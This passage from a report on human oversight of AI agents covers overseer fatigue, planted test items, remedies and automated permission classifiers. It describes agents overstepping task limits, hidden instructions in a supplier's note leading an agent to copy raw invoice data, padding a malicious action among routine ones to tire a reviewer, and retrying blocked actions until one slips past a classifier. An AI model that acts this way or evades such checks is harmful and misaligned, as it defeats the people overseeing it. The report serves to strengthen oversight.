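where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p̄ is their average. The constants are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The answer is 49 items in each period. If the overseer answers 200 prompts a day and one in 100 is planted, two planted items come up each day, so each period lasts about 25 working days. The employer can make the first comparison after about ten weeks.

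| Fall in hit rate | Planted items in each period | Working days in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 16 | 8 |
| 90% to 70% | 49 | 25 |
| 90% to 80% | 157 | 79 |
| 90% to 85% | 540 | 270 |

The smallest decline in an overseer's performance that an employer should be able to detect is partly a policy question. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective.

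Small teams will struggle to detect any drift short of a collapse. A developer who answers 40 prompts a day would need about 123 working days in each period, and by then the agent and the work will probably have changed. Planting a bad action in one of every 20 prompts would cut this to about 25 days, but would also make bad actions far more common than in normal work.

Pooling several people's results speeds up detection only if they drift together. Five overseers who each answer 200 prompts a day would together see 49 planted items in about five days. But if one of them falls from 90% to 70% and the others stay at 90%, the team's average falls only to 86%. Detecting that takes 816 items, or about 82 working days, more than three times as long as testing that person separately. But testing 20 overseers separately each month, with a 5% error rate, produces an average of one false alarm a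 month even if nobody has changed.

Drift within one session is impractical to measure in one person. An overseer who answers 200 prompts over eight hours sees a planted item in the first hour of work only once every four days. Collecting 49 items from the first hour and 49 from the last would take 196 working days with one overseer, or about ten with 20.

Researchers have pooled results across people to measure such declines. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of planted items at airport checkpoints that found a decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. Anthropic's experiment also compared different people early and late in a session, and found a fall from 17% to 5%. Detecting a fall of that size with the same power takes about 84 people in each group, provided that the timing is random. The result describes the average overseer, so it can't identify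 who needs a break.

### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate performance rather than to support oversight. Employers already do this in other fields. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores on planted items. In exam scoring, the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* lists retraining and dismissal among the possible consequences of poor results on planted responses.

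The objection is strongest where the numbers are small, because an employer could discipline somebody for bad luck. Reporting only team averages would protect individuals, but it would also hide the one person in five whose hit rate has collapsed. An employer could instead show overseers their own results and managers only the average, but managers would then depend on overseers to report their own decline. Employers don't seem to need to hide the fact that they run tests. The screeners Buser and colleagues studied knew that the airport was monitoring them with planted items, but not which bags contained them.

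Mitchell and colleagues also raise Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people are judged by it. Overseers can inflate review time by waiting before they click, much as drivers nudged the steering wheel with a knee, and they can meet a quota of objections by refusing harmless actions. Planted items are harder to game because catching one usually requires looking at it, but overseers can warn each other about them.

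The evidence from monitored workers is mixed. At the airport, scores on planted items still predicted the results of covert tests, so monitoring had not made the scores worthless. The markers in England knew they could lose their jobs over poor results. According to the report on their marking, this probably motivated them, so the checks may not reflect their other work. An employer can look for a gap between checked work and other work by occasionally planting a few items of an unfamiliar kind, with no reward or penalty attached. Overseers who catch the usual items but miss equally difficult new ones have probably learned what the usual test items look like.

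## Countering drift in overseers

The right remedy depends on how an overseer has drifted. For example, a break won't change what a team regards as acceptable, and a written rule won't help someone who has stopped reading the prompts. The table lists the main remedies and the kind of drift each one addresses.

| Drift | Remedies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Falling detection during a watch | Breaks, rotation, feedback | Laboratory trials, mostly with simple displays |
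| Alert fatigue | Fewer and clearer prompts, review of whole plans or batches | Short trials with simulated agents |
| Complacency and loss of skill | Recording one's own judgement first, regular practice without AI | Mostly proposals |
| Shifting norms | Written limits, outside reviewers | One short trial of written limits |
| Moral disengagement | Named responsibility, separating the reviewer from whoever gains by approval | Experiments on responsibility, none with agents |

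Most of the trials lasted minutes or days. They can show that a remedy improves judgement at the time, but they rarely show whether it slows drift over months.

### Breaks, rotation and feedback

Mackworth's half-hour break restored detection completely, but it lasted as long as the watch before it. Much shorter interruptions may also help. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment in which people watched a clock hand for double jumps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they caught fewer jumps and reacted more slowly to the flashes over time. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both declines, though the interruptions took up about a tenth of the working time.

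A single break may not fully restore vigilance. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people kept watch for 40 minutes with a break after the first 30. Their sensitivity was lower in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. The experiment did not compare them with people who worked straight through, so the break may have prevented a further decline.

Researchers don't yet know how best to arrange breaks, according to *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration*. It cites a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments, which found that looking at pictures of nature didn't help significantly more than the control conditions. One reason for the uncertainty is that targets in these tasks are rare, so each person gives few useful responses. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, a review of research on rest, notes that this makes the scores less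 reliable than those from faster tests.

When an overseer takes a break, the agent also has to stop or a colleague has to take over. Otherwise the overseer returns to a backlog and may rush through it. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks and sharing long jobs across shifts. But a colleague who takes over halfway may not know what the user told the agent at the start.

Rotation can at best restore the performance of a fresh overseer, which may be poor. If the decline among Anthropic's paid testers came entirely from the number of prompts they had answered, handing over to a colleague well before the fiftieth prompt might keep refusals near the early rate of 17%, but about five in six dangerous commands would still get through.

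Feedback mainly affects the criterion. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom were told after every answer whether they were right. Feedback reduced their bias towards one answer and made their confidence more accurate, but it did not improve their sensitivity, even after seven days of training. Feedback is therefore a reasonable remedy for an overseer who has become too reluctant to object, but it probably won't restore lost skill.

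The experiments on rare targets suggest that an overseer whose feedback is mostly about false alarms may object even less. Planted items can show overseers what they miss, and an employer can also tell them how much harm a miss would do.

### Fewer and clearer prompts

Some users respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that flaws in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, a setting approved every action automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

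*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the overseer can recognize the problem only by connecting the request with earlier steps.

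Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. The last two columns show the results of applying the earlier formulas to each group's pooled answers.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 1.4 | 0.56 |
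| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.8 | 0.19 |

More information seems to have made people better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and also more willing to object. The summary may not be better than the log. After adjustment, its effect could range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the danger depended on several steps in sequence, the summary made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests on each screen.

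The fuller screens also took about twice as long to review as the short description. An overseer with 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes reviewing them with the summary and 27 minutes with the short description. Clearer prompts could therefore make fatigue worse unless the number of prompts also falls. The trial was too short to test this, and its unsafe requests were far more common than they would be with a reliable agent.

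Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful with the rest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. One group decided on all 18 actions, while another decided on only ten because an AI model had already approved eight harmless ones. The second group approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the first.

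This result is weak evidence about fatigue, because the group with 18 prompts spent only about two and a half minutes on them in total. It does suggest that many people approve such actions even when they aren't tired. Some may also have welcomed the extra help. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, so the overseer can judge related actions in context. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people engage with larger decisions. But reviewing finished work protects only against changes that can still be undone, so the agent should work on a copy or leave irreversible steps until last. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should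 show whether an action is recoverable.

Wu, Yang and colleagues also propose to reduce prompts, using a permission assistant that predicts users' answers from their past decisions. But if a user was tired when making those decisions, the assistant could learn to approve what the user would have refused when alert. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, so a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as proof of trust.

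### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

If attention is limited, sending more actions to a reviewer can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews and then gets worse. At the nth review, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Each review beyond C lowers this chance by two percentage points until it reaches 20%.

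Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and C is 25. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. From the 26th to the 65th, the catch rate falls from 98% to 20%, and stays there for the last 35. If the dangerous actions are evenly spread, the reviewer catches about 56% of them.

Suppose an automatic score flags the 40 riskiest actions, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who sees only those 40 catches 94% of the dangerous actions among them, or about 75% of all dangerous actions. The 20% that were not flagged go ahead without review.

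| Policy | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|
| Review all 100 in the order they arrive | 56% |
| Review only the riskiest 40 | 75% |
| Review the riskiest 40 first, then the other 60 | 81% |
| Give 25 actions to each of four reviewers | 100% |

Reviewing every action works poorly in this model because harmless actions use up the overseer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. Someone who reviews a finished log can avoid this by starting with the riskiest items, but an overseer who answers prompts as they come up usually can't.

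The benefit of selection also depends on how accurate the risk score is. The selective policy would beat reviewing everything in order only if the 40 actions scored as riskiest contained more than 59% of the dangerous ones. In Turan's own simulation, an AI model scored 125 deliberately difficult actions, often badly. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and still let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

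An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by surrounding one malicious action with routine ones. In the simulation, a cautious policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A policy that sent only 26% kept the reviewer from tiring until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve behind all these figures and leaves fitting it to measurements of people to future work. A different curve can change the conclusion. If the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action fell by half a percentage point with each review beyond the 25th, instead of two, reviewing all 100 actions would catch about 86% of the dangerous ones, and reviewing the riskiest 40 would catch 79%. The model also leaves out recovery during breaks and assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, which is far from what Anthropic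 found in its testers. It supports the idea that attention can be a scarce resource, but it is not a sound basis for an employer to set a daily quota.

### Judging first and practising without AI

Mitchell and colleagues suggest countering complacency and automation bias by having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's. An overseer who has asked an agent to delete old branches might first write down that about a dozen should be deleted. If the agent then proposes to delete 40, the difference is easy to notice. An overseer who saw the agent's list first might have accepted 40 as normal.

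Such records can also show an overseer's own estimates gradually moving towards what the agent usually proposes, which may mean their standard is changing. But writing down an expectation takes time, and people who had to do it for every command would soon type anything that let them continue, so it seems better suited to plans and irreversible actions. Mitchell and colleagues add that early evidence suggests users may like a system less when it makes them rely on it less.

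They also suggest asking overseers questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on. An agent could easily draft a plausible answer, so the overseer would need to answer without its help.

One recommendation for countering loss of skill is to regularly do the underlying work without AI, or to rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. A developer might spend half a day every two weeks, or 5% of working time, writing database queries by hand. Nobody appears to have tested how much practice an overseer of agents needs. The practice should probably concentrate on emergency tasks, such as restoring a database, because everyday tasks may not maintain those skills.

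These remedies take time away from output, so employers have a reason to neglect them, especially when the agent rarely fails.

### Written limits and separated roles

A written limit gives a team something fixed to compare its current practice with. Yan's experiment also tested how well people set and keep such limits. Before supervising the same 18 actions, each person in a third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

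| | Decided on every action | AI model approved some actions | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when prompted about such an action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions as each action came up. They personally approved 133 of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead in this group.

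Selection could explain part of the group's higher approval rate, because "never" rules had already blocked some of the actions that strict participants would have refused. But it can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, although the experiment can't confirm this. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited more people only for this group.

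Requiring an agent to ask for approval gives little protection against drift, because it leaves the decision to the person whose standard may be changing. A prohibition gives more protection. For example, Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve some categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service. According to Anthropic, users who want such an action must leave the automated mode or run the command themselves. They can still cross the limit this way, but only deliberately.

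Prohibitions can also drift if a team may edit them whenever they become inconvenient. A company could record who changed each limit and on what evidence, and require approval for each change from someone outside the team. The outside reviewer should look at the agent's commands, not the team's summary of them. None of the trials described here tested whether outside review slows the loosening of standards.

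A natural remedy for moral disengagement is to make one named person responsible for each approval. Bandura's experiment on joint decisions supports this, though only for a single occasion. Naming someone is unlikely to help if that person has no time to read what they approve or no power to refuse it. Naming them would then create the kind of scapegoat that Elish describes.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people not oversee work they benefit from approving, and that employers drop output targets that reward quick approval. The first recommendation is difficult for an individual user, who both wants the result and approves the steps. Companies can follow it more easily by asking a colleague with no stake in the deadline to review the most dangerous actions, though that colleague may know less about what the user wanted.

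### The case for automated checks

Many of these remedies try to keep people attentive to mostly trivial decisions. An alternative is to let software make the routine ones. The best evidence for this is the experiment described earlier, in which Claude Code's classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than paid testers refused.

The classifier could also make human review more worthwhile. In earlier tests by Anthropic, it missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At those rates, the classifier would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would have 48 to read, and about one in six would be dangerous. That should reduce both fatigue and the effect of rarity, but about two dangerous actions would go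 ahead without human review.

Engineers can also design a classifier so that an agent's justifications can't influence it. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Engineers can then improve the classifier against a fixed test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

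Willison agrees that such a check is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but wants more independent confirmation of its safety.

### The case against automated checks

Automated checks do much worse when the danger depends on something the user never wrote down. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tasks, which included cancelling jobs and deleting old files, limited what the agent could touch. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that broke these limits and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones. There was no statistically reliable sign that they could tell the two apart.

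Missing information contributed to most of these errors. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the relevant limit appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a project without saying that it may delete only the user's own. Stronger models did not reliably help, but the results improved greatly when Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions.

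| Checker | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The agents also behaved better in 384 new runs with the limits stated, proposing no action that the researchers could identify as forbidden.

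These results suggest that it makes sense for the user to state the limits at the start, while fresh and thinking about the task, and for the software to apply them to every command. But the researchers derived their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real users may forget a limit or not realize that they need one. Yan's participants also mostly avoided committing themselves in advance. A user who reads a prompt can notice when the agent is about to break an unstated limit, but a classifier can't do this without information about that limit.

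Retries are another weakness. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code's agent receives an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over. If an agent still tried three versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because a classifier that recognizes one version will often recognize the next.

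Some attacks may also look routine. Willison's example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running its tests, using a program that actually steals data. He doubts that any such check could stop this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An overseer would probably approve the download too, so the example is a stronger argument for restricting what agents can access than for bringing back approval prompts.

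The objection about human skill is harder to answer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If software handles everything else, people will make these judgements with little recent practice, and they may assume the software would already have blocked anything dangerous. Keeping routine prompts is a poor way to preserve skill, since people who approve them by reflex learn little. An employer could instead send overseers a small random sample of the actions the classifier allowed, with enough time to investigate each one. This would give them practice and might reveal some dangerous actions the classifier missed.

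### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop the system. The rules cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so they would apply to an agent that screens job applicants but normally not to one that tidies a developer's code.

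The EU postponed these duties in 2026, and they don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, listed in Annex I, apply from 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act presumes that a system complies if it meets the official European standards, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly provided more time and changed little of substance. Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, whereas a critic worried about drift might object that it requires people to be able to oversee a system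 but doesn't require evidence that they keep that ability.

Recent guidance on agents is voluntary. Reid and colleagues wrote their report for Australia's industry department to help organizations choose controls for systems of several agents and govern them continuously, and it makes no policy recommendations. The European and British data-protection guidance described earlier goes further on measurement by including planted cases and rechecks of past decisions, but only as options.

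Aviation has firmer limits. US federal rules normally bar air traffic controllers from working more than ten hours in a row and require 24 consecutive hours off in every seven days. Under EU rules, baggage screeners should not normally examine a continuous flow of X-ray images for more than 20 minutes, after which they need at least ten minutes away from the task. Screeners must also renew their certification at least every three years.

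A similar time limit would best suit live monitoring of agents. For permission prompts, a limit on their number might make more sense, since the rate can vary from ten a day to ten a minute. There is too little evidence to set either limit. The earlier comparison with longer shifts suggests that even for screeners, the 20-minute rule may be stricter than necessary.

No AI rule appears to require employers to measure how well overseers perform over time. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible, and the Act requires employers to choose competent, trained overseers. An employer could meet its requirement on an overseer's first day and never find out that the person's catch rate had halved after a year.
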